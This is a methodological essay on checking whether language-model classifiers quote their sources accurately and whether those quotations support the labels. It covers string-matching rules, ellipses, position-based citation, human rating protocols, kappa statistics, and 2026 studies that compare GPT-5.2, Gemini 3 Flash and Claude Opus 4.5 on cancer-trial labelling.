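With strict matching, a reviewer knows that every word of a quotation that passes is in the source, in that order, and can look at the failures separately. As models get better at copying, fewer quotations fail. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a strict program that allows differences only in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. A quotation must be one unbroken passage of at least two words and eight characters. When a claim compares figures from a given year, each quotation must name that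 year and no other. The rules on inferences, including this one, blocked 6–15% of proposed findings, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked findings were wrong.

A compromise is to tolerate most differences but require negations and numbers to match exactly. Suppose a program accepts a score of 0.8 or more, provided that the quotation and the aligned source passage contain the same numbers and the same negating words. It would treat four cases like this:

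| Source | Quotation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012 | date of hearing January 17, 2012 | 0.886 | Correctly accepted |
| The patient did not report chest pain during exercise | The patient did report chest pain during exercise | 0.925 | Correctly rejected |
| The patient has a history of hypertension | The patient has a history of hypotension | 0.951 | Wrongly accepted |
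| Blood pressure l30/80 (a scanning error, with the letter "l" for "1") | Blood pressure 130/80 | 0.952 | Wrongly rejected |

The compromise catches the missing "not" but still accepts a quotation in which the model has changed "high blood pressure" to "low blood pressure". It also depends on a list of negating words, which may include "not" and "no" but miss others that doctors use, such as "denies", "without" and "ruled out". The wrongly rejected blood pressure is less of a concern, because a person should probably compare a corrected number with the scanned page anyway. The rule is better than a threshold alone, and I would use it to decide which quotations a person reads first, but not to approve quotations that no one will read.

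### Ellipses

A model may shorten a quotation by replacing some of its words with an ellipsis, which is sometimes the natural way to quote. For example, if a statute reads "No person shall (a) sell or (b) import a banned product", someone interested only in imports would leave out the part about selling. *GRACE* (2026), which builds a set of questions about Canadian law, found that the model Nemotron often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant subparagraph in this way. A plain substring test would have marked these quotations as fabricated, so *GRACE* accepts separate fragments if each occurs verbatim in the statute.

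Zhang, Chen and colleagues have a stricter rule. The fragments must appear in their original order, and at least two must remain after the program ignores any shorter than ten characters. A misleading quotation can still pass. The clinical note reads, "Patient denies chest pain. Her father had a heart attack at 52. She stopped smoking in March." A model could label this *patient has had a heart attack* and quote "chest pain … heart attack at 52". Both fragments are genuine, long enough and in the right order, so the quotation passes. But it combines a symptom the patient denied with her father's heart attack, and a reader would take both to be hers.

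Limiting the distance between fragments doesn't solve this. Quid, a quotation finder on the Python Package Index (PyPI), by default joins fragments around an ellipsis only if they are within ten tokens of each other, but only four words separate "chest pain" from "heart attack" in the note. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges how original a research paper is, halves a quotation's score if neighbouring fragments are more than 300 tokens apart. The score can't exceed 1 and must be above 0.6 to pass, so halving it guarantees rejection. That limit works for a long paper, but the whole clinical note has only 17 words.

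Requiring the fragments to come from the same sentence works better. It rejects the combined medical histories and still accepts the shortened statute. But it also accepts "The patient did … report chest pain", in which the ellipsis replaces "not". To catch that, the program has to check the omitted words for negations or show them to the reader.

The simplest rule is to ban ellipses, and with recent models this may exclude very few quotations. For eleven of the fourteen models that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested, at most 0.3% of quotations passed under the rule that allows ellipses.

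### Returning positions instead of words

A language model can also select its evidence by position, as older rationale systems did. A program can number the sentences of the source, ask the model for the numbers of the sentences that support its label, and copy out those sentences. For the clinical note, the model would return *former smoker* and the number 3, and the program would print "She stopped smoking in March."

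James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this method in *RIGOURATE* to find evidence for claims in the abstracts and introductions of machine-learning papers. Several models selected sentence numbers from the body of each paper, and a program merged neighbouring sentences into passages. Of 100 selections checked by hand, more than 91% were correct. The models usually agreed on the central evidence but differed over how much of the surrounding text to include.

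Copying whole sentences also prevents some quotations that mislead by leaving out part of a sentence. If a model cites sentence 2 for *patient has had a heart attack*, the reader sees "Her father had a heart attack at 52" and can reject the label. Citing by sentence number doesn't help when the missing context is in the previous sentence. "She stopped smoking in March" could be about the patient or her mother, depending on what came before it.

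The drawback of quoting by position is that whole sentences or lines contain more than the reader needs. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) compared line numbers with direct copying on 96 questions about hospital guidelines. With line numbers, gpt-oss-120b found 94% of the reference answer's words, up from 83% with copying. But the share of its own words that belonged in the reference answer fell from 79% to 54%, and its average answer grew from 45 words to 109. The problem was worse in long national guidelines, where GPT-5-mini returned an average of 441 words by line number and 69 by copying, compared with 28 in the reference answers.

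Three clinicians reviewed the line-number answers to the 96 hospital questions. They rated four answers (4.2%) irrelevant and found unnecessary additions in 29%, although every line in those answers came from a guideline.

Asking for character positions instead of sentence numbers would allow shorter quotations, but models count characters badly. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, therefore has the model copy a quotation and uses a program to find where it starts and ends. This requires matching again, and Guan notes that the program may find a different occurrence of the same words. Models can also give positions that don't exist. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) found models citing plausible line numbers in files that were not there, so a program should check that every position is within the source.

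Quoting by position can make a model's mistakes harder to detect. If a model makes a mistake while copying a quotation, the text usually fails to match, so someone knows to check it. If it gives sentence number 2 instead of 3, the program prints a real sentence, such as one about the patient's father, and string matching can't detect the mistake. A designer could ask for the first few words of the sentence as well as its number, so that a program can check whether they agree. The model also needs a way to answer that no sentence supports the label, or it may pick one that doesn't.

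### Citation features from model providers

Some companies build this kind of quotation into their products. *Citations*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature of its Claude models, explains that software divides each document into sentences before Claude cites them. Claude marks its citations in an internal format, and the software converts these into quoted text and a location, given as a range of characters in plain text or pages in a PDF. Developers can also divide a document into blocks themselves, which might suit a transcript or a list.

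In another version of the page, Anthropic writes that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. A pointer is valid if it leads to text that exists, even if that text doesn't support the claim.

The feature may also leave some labels without a citation. The documentation warns that a prompt asking only for JSON output may produce few citations or none. It advises developers to ask for one line per field and then check that each field has a value and a citation.

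### Restricting what the model can write

Designers who control how a model generates text can also block any token that would make a quotation depart from the source, as DeepMind did with GopherCite. This restricted decoding can't determine where a quotation should begin or end. When Zhang, Gao and colleagues applied a rule of this kind to three small models, the share of passages reproduced exactly averaged 51.6%, slightly lower than without it. The rule failed on every contract, because the models had to put the clauses inside JSON strings. They also tested CopyGen, a small trained add-on that controls when the model starts copying, how much it copies and when it stops. CopyGen raised the average to 70.3%, and combining it with further training of the models raised the average to 95.2%.

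Restricted decoding also cannot make the model choose the right passage, as the GopherCite tests showed. *PEER* (2022), a language model for editing text, had the same problem. Its designers used restricted decoding and told the model where each quotation should go, but without extra training in choosing quotations, the model did no better than a baseline that took the opening of the document.

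## What human readers judge when they judge relevance

A program can ensure that a quotation comes from the source, but teams still need a model or a person to judge whether it is evidence for the label. Researchers ask human judges whether a quotation is "relevant", "useful" or "supporting", and each of those words combines several questions.

### Four questions in one

A reader can ask four things about a quotation:

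- Topic: does it bear on the question that the label answers?
- Direction: does it favour the label or count against it?
- Sufficiency: is it enough by itself, or would the reader need to know more?
- Context: does it still mean the same when the reader sees the words around it?

A quotation is relevant if it is on the topic. It gives at least partial support if it also favours the label, and full support if it is enough by itself to justify the label. A quotation can meet one of these conditions but not another, as in these examples from the clinical note ("Patient denies chest pain. Her father had a heart attack at 52. She stopped smoking in March.").

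| Label | Quotation | On the topic? | Favours the label? | Enough by itself? | Same in context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former smoker | "She stopped smoking in March" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Former smoker | "Patient denies chest pain" | No | No | No | Yes |
| Current smoker | "She stopped smoking in March" | Yes | No, it counts against it | No | Yes |
| High risk of heart disease | "Her father had a heart attack at 52" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
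| Has chest pain | "chest pain" | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

The note says "Patient denies chest pain", but the model quotes only "chest pain". Those two words are in the note, so they pass every string test. Doctors often list symptoms without a verb, so a reader who sees only the quotation will probably assume that the patient has chest pain. If the model had quoted all four words for the same label, any reader would have rejected the quotation, because it plainly counts against the label.

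Every quotation leaves something out, so raters need a rule for when an omission matters. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context is a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict from true to false, or the reverse. For example, restoring an omitted "denies" changes the verdict on the label *has chest pain* from true to false. Shortening "She stopped smoking in March" to "She stopped smoking" doesn't change the verdict on *former smoker*, but it would matter if the label were *stopped smoking this year*.

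*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which traces mistakes in AI research assistants, uses a related test. An extracted snippet passes if the source document as a whole supports it. Otherwise, the paper records the error as "snippet missing context". The note as a whole does not support "chest pain", so the quotation fails this test.

Misleading cuts also occur in journalism. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (2023) uses the term contextomy for quoting people out of context in a way that alters their intended meaning. It distinguishes this from edits such as correcting grammar or replacing a pronoun with a name. A substring test rejects the harmless change of pronoun but accepts the misleading cut.

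*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* keeps most of these questions separate. After the string match, a language model acting as an auditor reports whether the quotations support the claim, refute it or do neither. It must separately confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Human raters could fill in the same form, which would show which of their answers differed, unlike a single "relevant" box.

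### Showing and hiding the context

Anyone planning a rating exercise has to choose whether to show raters the quotation alone or with the surrounding text. Ratings of the quotation alone show whether a busy reviewer could accept the label on the spot, but raters need the context to judge whether the quotation is fair to the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave their model judge the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the guideline the quotations came from. GopherCite's raters worked under a similar restriction.

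Context can make a verdict worse or better:

| Label | Quotation | Verdict on the quotation alone | Verdict with the whole note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has chest pain | "chest pain" | Supports | Contradicts |
| Patient has had a heart attack | "had a heart attack at 52" | Partly supports (who had it?) | Does not support |
| Former smoker | "She stopped" | Does not support (stopped what?) | Supports |
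| Former smoker | "She stopped smoking in March" | Supports | Supports |

*Toxicity Detection* (2020) measured how often context changes how toxic people find an online comment. One group of annotators judged 250 comments without context, while another group also saw the comment that each one was answering. The group with context found 9 comments more toxic and 4 less toxic, or 5.2% in all. A phrase cut from the middle of a sentence depends more on its surroundings than a complete comment does, so the share could well be higher for short quotations.

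Annotators do not always read the context they are given. In preliminary experiments, researchers showed annotators several earlier comments, and they tended to ignore them all. The researchers then added a question asking whether the parent comment was more, less or equally toxic, which forced annotators to look at it. A study of quotations could similarly ask raters to name the subject of the quoted sentence.

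Sometimes a reader needs more context than the sentence on either side. *Re3* (2024), which studies how authors revise papers, gives the example of a renamed method. An annotator who sees only the old and new sentences might think that the authors had switched to a different method. Comparing both versions of the whole paper shows that they had only changed the name throughout.

A protocol can collect one verdict on the quotation alone and another on the quotation in context, provided it collects them in that order. The rater first sees the label, its written definition and the quotation, and answers the questions on topic, direction and sufficiency. The software saves those answers and then shows the surrounding text, and the rater says whether the verdict changes. The reverse order would not work, because a rater who has read "denies chest pain" cannot judge "chest pain" as if they had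 never seen "denies".

### Scales, blinding and disputes

The rating scale determines which mistakes raters can report. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had people judge whether cited passages supported sentences written by question-answering systems. Their scale had three levels: full support if the passage supported all the information in the sentence, partial support if it supported some, and no support if it was "completely irrelevant". A passage that contradicts the sentence does not fit any of these well. A rater using this scale to judge the label *has chest pain* would have to mark "Patient denies chest pain" as no support, the same rating as an unrelated passage.

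Zhang, Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding a fourth category for contradiction. *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims in peer reviews against the reviewed papers, adds "Not Determined" for claims that are too vague to verify or depend on outside knowledge. This lets a rater report a fault in the claim instead of blaming the evidence. But the category also covers cases where the paper lacks the evidence, so it would be better to ask raters for their reason as well.

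Finer rating scales produce more disagreement without always producing more information. Human raters in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 and disagreed most often over whether to give a 1 or a 2. Averaging can also hide differences between individual ratings. Thakur and colleagues counted partial support as half a point, so ten partly supported sentences would score the same as five fully supported and five unsupported ones, though a reviewer would have very different work to do in each case.

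Raters should not know how confident the model was, which model produced the quotation or what another judge decided. When Thakur and colleagues had people judge 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts, the human verdicts matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. For another 4,165 pairs, people saw GPT-4o's verdict first, and agreement rose to 72%. The two sets covered different topics, which may explain some of the rise, but the researchers also observed that people tended to accept the verdict they were shown unless it was obviously wrong.

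Raters have to see the label to judge whether the quotation supports it, so a designer cannot hide it. The designer can instead mix in decoys, such as genuine sentences paired with labels from other documents. Raters who approve many decoys are probably approving everything. In the GopherCite evaluation, random Wikipedia sentences served as decoys, and raters rejected nearly all of them.

At least two people should practise on examples and then rate each quotation independently. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* gave its four annotators an orientation session and calibration tasks, then had two of them judge each of 50 sentences independently. The team should keep these first ratings even if the raters later resolve their disagreements, because agreement reached by discussion is weak evidence of how clear the task was.

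When raters disagree, researchers decide by discussion, by majority vote or by rejecting anything that one rater rejects. *What Makes an Ideal Quote?* (2026) used the last method, which is the strictest. Three annotators checked 1,000 quotations that a model had explained and labelled, and the researchers removed a quotation if any annotator thought the model had distorted its meaning. In a typical failure, the model had labelled a quotation about everyday perseverance as being about wealth and fame.

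Rejecting a quotation whenever any rater objects removes more bad quotations than a majority vote does, but also more good ones. If each of three raters independently rejects 5% of the good quotations and passes 20% of the bad ones, the strict rule loses 14.3% of the good and keeps 0.8% of the bad, while a majority vote loses 0.7% of the good and keeps 10.4% of the bad. The strict rule therefore suits a collection that can lose some good quotations. A majority vote suits an estimate of how often a classifier's quotations are good, as long as bad ones are rare.

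### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of quotations on which two raters gave the same verdict. Raters can score well on it by luck, however. If both call nearly everything relevant, they will usually agree even if neither reads the quotations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreements and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater kept the same proportion of "relevant" verdicts but handed them out at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two people rate 100 quotations:

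| | Second rater: relevant | Second rater: irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: relevant** | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| **First rater: irrelevant** | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| **Total** | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 70 + 15 = 85 of the 100 quotations, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "relevant" for 0.78 × 0.77 = 0.601 of the quotations and "irrelevant" for 0.22 × 0.23 = 0.051, so *p*ₑ is 0.651. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.57.

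Kappa is so much lower than 85% because most of the quotations are relevant, which makes agreement by chance likely. The effect is easy to see if the raters have the same 15 disputes but the other 85 quotations are divided differently:

| Both say relevant | Both say irrelevant | Disputed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 42 | 15 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 70 | 15 | 15 | 85% | 0.57 |
| 83 | 2 | 15 | 85% | 0.13 |

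According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), researchers commonly treat a kappa above 0.6 as substantial agreement, while one below 0.4 suggests that the rating instructions are ambiguous and need revision. Under that rule, the instructions would be acceptable in the top row and need revision in the bottom row, although the raters disagreed equally often in both. A low kappa is a reason to examine the disagreements, but it doesn't show what caused them.

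The bottom row is plausible, since good classifiers mostly produce good quotations. *ragR* (2026) compared an automatic evaluator with human annotators who judged whether retrieved text supported a series of statements. In one experiment they agreed on 98.7% of the verdicts, yet kappa was −0.010. Nearly all the statements were supported, and the evaluator and the annotators seldom agreed on which few were not. The paper also reports an AC1 of 0.986. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts.

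For that result, kappa alone would suggest that the two judges were guessing, though they nearly always agree, and AC1 alone would obscure their failure to agree on which statements were unsupported. It therefore helps to report agreement on each verdict separately. In the worked example, the raters gave 155 "relevant" verdicts, and 140 of them (90%) were on quotations that both called relevant. They gave 45 "irrelevant" verdicts, and 30 of them (67%) matched. The lower figure matters more to anyone who wants to find bad evidence.

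Kappa is also imprecise when the sample is small. For the 100 quotations above, the approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.37 to 0.77. Weighted kappa is often a better fit for graded scales, because it counts a disagreement between neighbouring grades as smaller than one between opposite ends of the scale.

### Why approval rates differ so widely

In published studies, people approve between about a third and nearly all of the evidence. Much of this variation comes from researchers showing people different quotations and asking them different questions.

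The highest rate comes from physicians who reviewed evidence for diagnoses already known to be correct. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 published medical cases and their correct diagnoses, and the model selected passages that supported each diagnosis or helped distinguish it from others. Each passage had to be an exact substring of the case. Three physicians independently judged the same 515 passages from 100 cases, with each passage highlighted in the full text. They called the passage both relevant and useful in 1,419 of 1,545 judgements (91.8%). By majority vote, 507 of the 515 (98.4%) met both standards.

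A fair amount of doubt does not show in the majority vote. The physicians withheld full approval 126 times, and the eight passages that lost the vote account for at most 24 of these. If the vote combined each physician's verdicts on relevance and usefulness, the other 102 must each concern a different passage. At least 110 passages, or 21%, would then have had a physician who did not fully approve. Most of these doubts were probably mild, since the audit reports a rate of only 2.0% for negative judgements.

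A classifier's quotations will usually do worse than this, because it also has to find evidence for wrong labels. Zeng and colleagues describe their review as a plausibility check and leave larger blinded reviews to future work. They also asked whether the quotations omitted anything important, which few other studies do. A majority of the physicians found no missing evidence in 83 cases, minor gaps in 13 and major gaps in none. They reached no majority on the other four.

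People approved far fewer quotations when they judged only the doubtful ones. In *A systematic workflow for utilizing and evaluating large language models*, Wenderoth, von Philipsborn and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to find arguments against a tax on animal-based foods in 46 German news articles. It had to quote each argument and assign it to one of ten categories, called frames. GPT-5 returned 129 pairs of quotation and frame. A program counted 79 of them as correct because an expert had already found the same frame in the same article. Two of the researchers independently judged the remaining 50, discussed their differences and accepted 24 (48%). One of the 50 quotations was not in the article.

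The 48% therefore describes the cases where GPT-5 and the expert had already differed. Adding the 79 matches gives 103 acceptable pairs out of 129, or 79.8%. That figure may be slightly too high, because nobody reread the matches, and in about 5% of them GPT-5 had quoted a different passage than the expert had.

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a passage can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. The software it describes uses GPT-5.1 to extract passages from scientific papers and sort them into those that support a claim and those that contradict it. A doctoral student familiar with the subject examined all 113 excerpts that participants in a study might see. The published percentages imply that the software had classed 102 of these as supporting. The student agreed with 75 of those 102 classifications (73.5%) and judged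 25 of the other 27 excerpts to be broadly relevant but lacking specific evidence.

Nearly all the excerpts would have passed if the student had been asked only whether they were on topic. Asking whether they supported the claims exposed a problem with a quarter of them. The exact share is uncertain because the excerpts concerned only two claims and had only one judge, which also makes it impossible to calculate how well a second reader would have agreed.

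A broad word such as "useful" can mix the questions together, as it did in an early study of hospital records. In *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023) used two models, Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct, to find signs and risk factors of a suspected diagnosis. Three radiologists, with 8 to 25 years of experience, first checked whether each piece of evidence was in the patient's notes. If it was, they imagined reviewing an emergency patient's scan when they already suspected the diagnosis, and rated the evidence's relevance on a five-point scale from "not useful" to "very useful".

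The models wrote their evidence in their own words, and the radiologists found that Flan-T5 had invented 9.4% of its evidence and Mistral-Instruct 4.9%. An older search method, included for comparison, copied sentences from the notes and so could not invent anything. The researchers still asked the radiologists whether its sentences were in the notes, so that the question would not reveal which system had produced them. The search method's evidence was the least useful of the three. In two sets of records, the radiologists found 34.4% and 39.7% of its sentences useful, compared with 47.7% and 59.0% of Mistral-Instruct's evidence. The search method always returned 20 sentences, however little the notes contained, which must have lowered its score.

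One radiologist preferred the search method in a case of suspected demyelination, a loss of the insulation around nerve fibres, where it had found passages from a pathology report suggesting that the patient had a brain tumour instead. The radiologist rated these passages useful or very useful, although they counted against the suspected diagnosis. A doctor needs such evidence to make a diagnosis, but a classifier that attached it to the label *demyelination* would have made a mistake.

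The middle of the scale also covered different faults. "Partially useful" meant that only some of the stated reasons were relevant. "Weak correlation" meant that a reason was plausible but slight, as when a model cited a motorcycle accident as evidence of air inside the skull. An accident makes a head injury more likely, and a head injury can let air in, so the evidence is on topic and favours the diagnosis but is far from sufficient.

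The radiologists agreed on relevance with an average kappa of 0.68. They judged only ten pieces of evidence, all from one patient, because their time was scarce. When ten items are split evenly between two verdicts, changing one verdict moves kappa by about 0.2, so this result is a poor guide to how well radiologists would agree in general.

### Why competent readers disagree

Two careful readers can understand a text the same way and still mark different evidence in it. They may differ over length: one may highlight "stopped smoking" and another the whole sentence, though both would probably accept either version as support for *former smoker*. The annotators of the Czech and Slovak articles also differed over length. Their highlights had an overlap score of only about 48 out of 100, even though the guidelines from Jarolím and colleagues asked for the minimal passage.

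Readers may also choose different passages. The admission note, a nurse's checklist and the discharge letter in a long medical record might all mention that a patient stopped smoking. James and colleagues inspected disagreements among models that selected evidence from scientific papers, and found that some had retrieved only part of the relevant evidence while others had added weaker or more indirect passages. People selecting evidence also have to decide which passages to include.

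Neither kind of difference shows that a quotation is bad, so a researcher who compares a model's quotations with one person's highlights will mark some good quotations as wrong. Wenderoth and colleagues allowed for this by treating two quotations as equivalent if they were more than 70% alike, one contained the other, or they shared a sentence. Asking people to judge the model's quotations directly avoids the problem.

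Readers with different background knowledge can disagree about whether a quotation supports a claim. One case annotated for *EviDx* concerns Meckel's diverticulum, a small pouch in the intestine that can bleed. The annotated evidence includes the words "a Meckel scan failed to identify a source of GI bleeding". A lay reader would take this as evidence against the diagnosis. It was included because the scan misses many cases in adults, so a negative result does not rule the condition out. Even for a specialist, the quotation only removes an objection to the diagnosis.

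Raters therefore need to know how much of their own knowledge to use. If a hospital wants quotations that a cardiologist can check quickly, cardiologists should rate them and may draw on their training. If patients will use the quotations to dispute a label, raters should judge each quotation only by what its words convey.

Labels can also be vague or overlap. For 24 of the 50 extra pairs in the framing study, the expert had marked the same passage but assigned it to a different frame. In 19 of these, the expert had chosen one of the 44 frames that the researchers had not given to GPT-5. For example, GPT-5's list included the frame that the government could not earmark the tax revenue, but not the frame that earmarking would break EU law. A quotation about EU law fits both. The researchers accepted such pairs because they had given GPT-5 no definitions of the frames, only their names and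 two examples of each.

### Rater errors and badly defined labels

Some disagreements come from judges' mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 sentence-passage pairs on which the original human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. The original judges had sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. One passage said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were 19 when they dated, and a judge marked a sentence saying the same thing as unsupported. Judges had also approved sentences that the passage did not support, and the researchers suspect that these judges relied on what they remembered about the topic.

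A rater who has made this kind of mistake will usually concede it when someone points to the words. The mistakes should also be scattered over many labels or concentrated in one person. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) found that leaving out one annotator raised the agreement between human annotators from 47.7 to 51.8 on a 100-point scale. This increase suggests a problem with one person's work, which more training or a replacement might fix, but it doesn't prove there was one, because the excluded annotator may be the only one who followed the instructions correctly.

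The label is the more likely cause if the disputes cluster around it and both raters stand by their verdicts after rereading. Suppose 12 of the 15 disputes in the worked example concern *former smoker*. One rater accepts "She stopped smoking in March" for a note written in April. The other rejects it because a person who quit a month ago may well start again. They agree on what the quotation means and on what happened, but disagree about how long someone must go without smoking to count as a former smoker.

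To resolve the raters' disagreement over *former smoker*, someone has to decide what the label means, for example that the patient has not smoked for at least six months. More careful reading would not settle it, and a third rater's vote would only show which definition is more popular. Two new raters can then judge a fresh set of quotations using the written definition. If they agree much more often on *former smoker* and about as often as before on the other labels, the lack of a shared definition caused the disagreement. The classifier also needs the new definition, since it had been choosing labels and quotations without one.

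## Genuine quotations that fail to support the claim: two experiments

Two studies from 2026 searched the source for each quotation, then used a model to judge whether the quotation supported what the tested model had written. *Show Your Work* tested a classifier that sorted cancer trials, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested answers to questions about clinical guidelines. In both studies, the judges rejected far more quotations than the string search did.

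### Sorting cancer trials

The models in *Show Your Work* labelled each of 200 trials LOCALIZED if it admitted only patients whose cancer had not spread, METASTATIC if it admitted only patients whose cancer had spread, or BOTH if it admitted both groups. The label NEITHER covered the rest, such as screening trials of people without known cancer. A model could also answer UNCLEAR, which the researchers counted as an abstention.

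The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. One prompt asked for a label alone, and the other for a label and a verbatim quotation from the abstract. Each request was independent, so a model asked for a quotation had no access to the label it had given without one. The researchers sent every request three times, for a total of 600 runs per model with each prompt.

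The program that checked the quotations normalised spacing and removed any quotation marks around them, but made no other changes. A capital added to the first word, a changed dash or an ellipsis was therefore enough to make a quotation fail. The models' input also included the title, but the paper describes a search of the abstract only, so a quotation from the title would presumably have failed too.

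| Share of 600 runs | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable label, no quotation required | 86.2% | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| Usable label, quotation required | 84.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% |
| Genuine quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Genuine quotation and correct label | 77.0% | 86.2% | 70.8% |

The third row understates how accurately the models copied, because a model that abstained did not have to quote anything. Of the quotations the models returned, 98.8% of GPT-5.2's, 97.2% of Gemini's and 96.5% of Claude's passed the search.

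Having to quote made all three models abstain slightly more often. Gemini's share of invalid outputs also rose, from 1.5% to 5.0%. The largest effect was a drop in Claude's accuracy. Judged by the majority answer from its three runs on each trial, Claude was correct on 157 of the 200 trials without quoting and 145 with it. A difference that large would be unlikely if the requirement had no effect (p = 0.009). The changes in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Gemini were small enough to be due to chance.

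This comparison appears to count abstentions as errors, but they can't fully explain the fall in Claude's accuracy, which dropped by six percentage points while abstentions rose by less than two. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the strict matching rule may have contributed, since it left no way to present evidence from two places. A model that has to produce one quotation may choose a label that one quotation can support.

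### Why the string search did not find the wrong labels

*Show Your Work* tested whether discarding every output whose quotation fails the search would improve a classifier's labels. It measured this with macro-F1, a score on which a model cannot do well merely by getting the most common label right.

The calculation starts with two figures for each label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of the texts that deserved the label and received it. F1 combines the two:

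F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Windisch and colleagues, from the same research group, give an example from another task, in which models classified trials as positive or negative according to whether they had met their main goal. Of the 250 trials, 146 were positive. A program that always answered "positive" would be right 58.4% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 0.37, the average of 0.74 for positive trials and 0 for negative ones.

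| Outputs kept | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only, no quotation required | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.828 |
| Quotation required, all answers | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.777 |
| Only answers with a genuine quotation | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.774 |
| Only answers that a model judge called supported | 0.924–0.947 | 0.932–0.951 | 0.856–0.917 |

Discarding the failed quotations changed macro-F1 by at most 0.003, and for Claude it lowered the score. One reason is that the search rejected only about 6 quotations from GPT-5.2, 16 from Gemini and 20 from Claude.

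Even so, Claude's score could have risen if most of the rejected quotations had come with wrong labels. If all 20 had, removing them would have raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by almost three percentage points. But the search passed 122 outputs in which Claude's label was wrong, more than a fifth of those with a genuine quotation. A model can misread which patients a trial admitted and still copy a sentence from the abstract perfectly.

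### What the model judges accepted

The researchers then gave each label and its quotation to a model judge, without the abstract, and asked it to answer SUPPORTED or NOT SUPPORTED. Each of the three models judged all three sets of outputs.

| Model that chose the label | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.8% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.0% | 59.0% | 49.5% |
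| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 73.5% | 73.2% |

*Show Your Work* presents these percentages as shares of the predictions that came with evidence, but the figures for GPT-5.2 can't be. The model returned 506 quotations, and no whole number out of 506 rounds to 73.8% (373 gives 73.7% and 374 gives 73.9%). The other two figures in its row are impossible for the same reason. All nine percentages are possible as shares of the 600 runs, so the researchers probably counted abstentions as unsupported.

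If so, the judges accepted 88–93% of the quotations that GPT-5.2 returned, 71–78% of Claude's and 51–63% of Gemini's, which are higher rates than the published range of 48.0–78.8% suggests. GPT-5.2's quotations would then have been judged to support the claim only somewhat less often than they were copied accurately, while for Gemini the gap would still be large.

Keeping only the supported answers helped Claude most, raising its macro-F1 from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge. It also reduced the share of runs with a usable answer from 94.5% to between 67% and 74%. The score rose because the judges set aside many of Claude's mistakes, not because any label improved. They also set aside some correct answers.

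Gemini's labels were already good, so the same procedure had less room to improve them. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it discarded about half of Gemini's runs, and macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.932. Gemini gave a correct label and a genuine quotation in 517 runs, but the most lenient judge accepted at most 354 of Gemini's outputs, so even that judge rejected at least 163 correct labels backed by genuine quotations.

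The judges did not obviously favour their own quotations. Gemini was the most lenient judge of every model's quotations, including its own, while GPT-5.2 rated its own quotations lower than the other judges did. But no human rated any of these quotations. The judges had no access to the correct labels, so the rise in macro-F1 is indirect evidence that their ratings reflected something real, but it can't show whether a particular rejection was fair.

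### Accurate labels with poor quotations

Gemini had the highest macro-F1 of the three models, but every judge rated its quotations as the least supportive. It was also the least consistent in what it quoted. To compare two quotations from repeated runs, the researchers divided the number of distinct words that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The average was about 0.90 for GPT-5.2 and Claude but 0.66 for Gemini, even though Gemini usually gave the same label each time.

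One explanation is that Gemini did not need the quoted passage to choose the label. In the other study by Windisch and colleagues, the same version of Gemini identified successful trials from their titles alone with 88% accuracy, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Claude. A title such as "Chemotherapy for metastatic pancreatic cancer" would also reveal the label in the present task. Gemini could then have chosen the label from the title and looked for a suitable passage in the abstract afterwards.

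Gemini does use the abstracts, however. When Windisch and colleagues rewrote them to reverse each trial's result, Gemini's answers matched the new text 98% of the time. It evidently uses whatever is informative, but requiring a quotation doesn't ensure that the quotation contains the most informative words.

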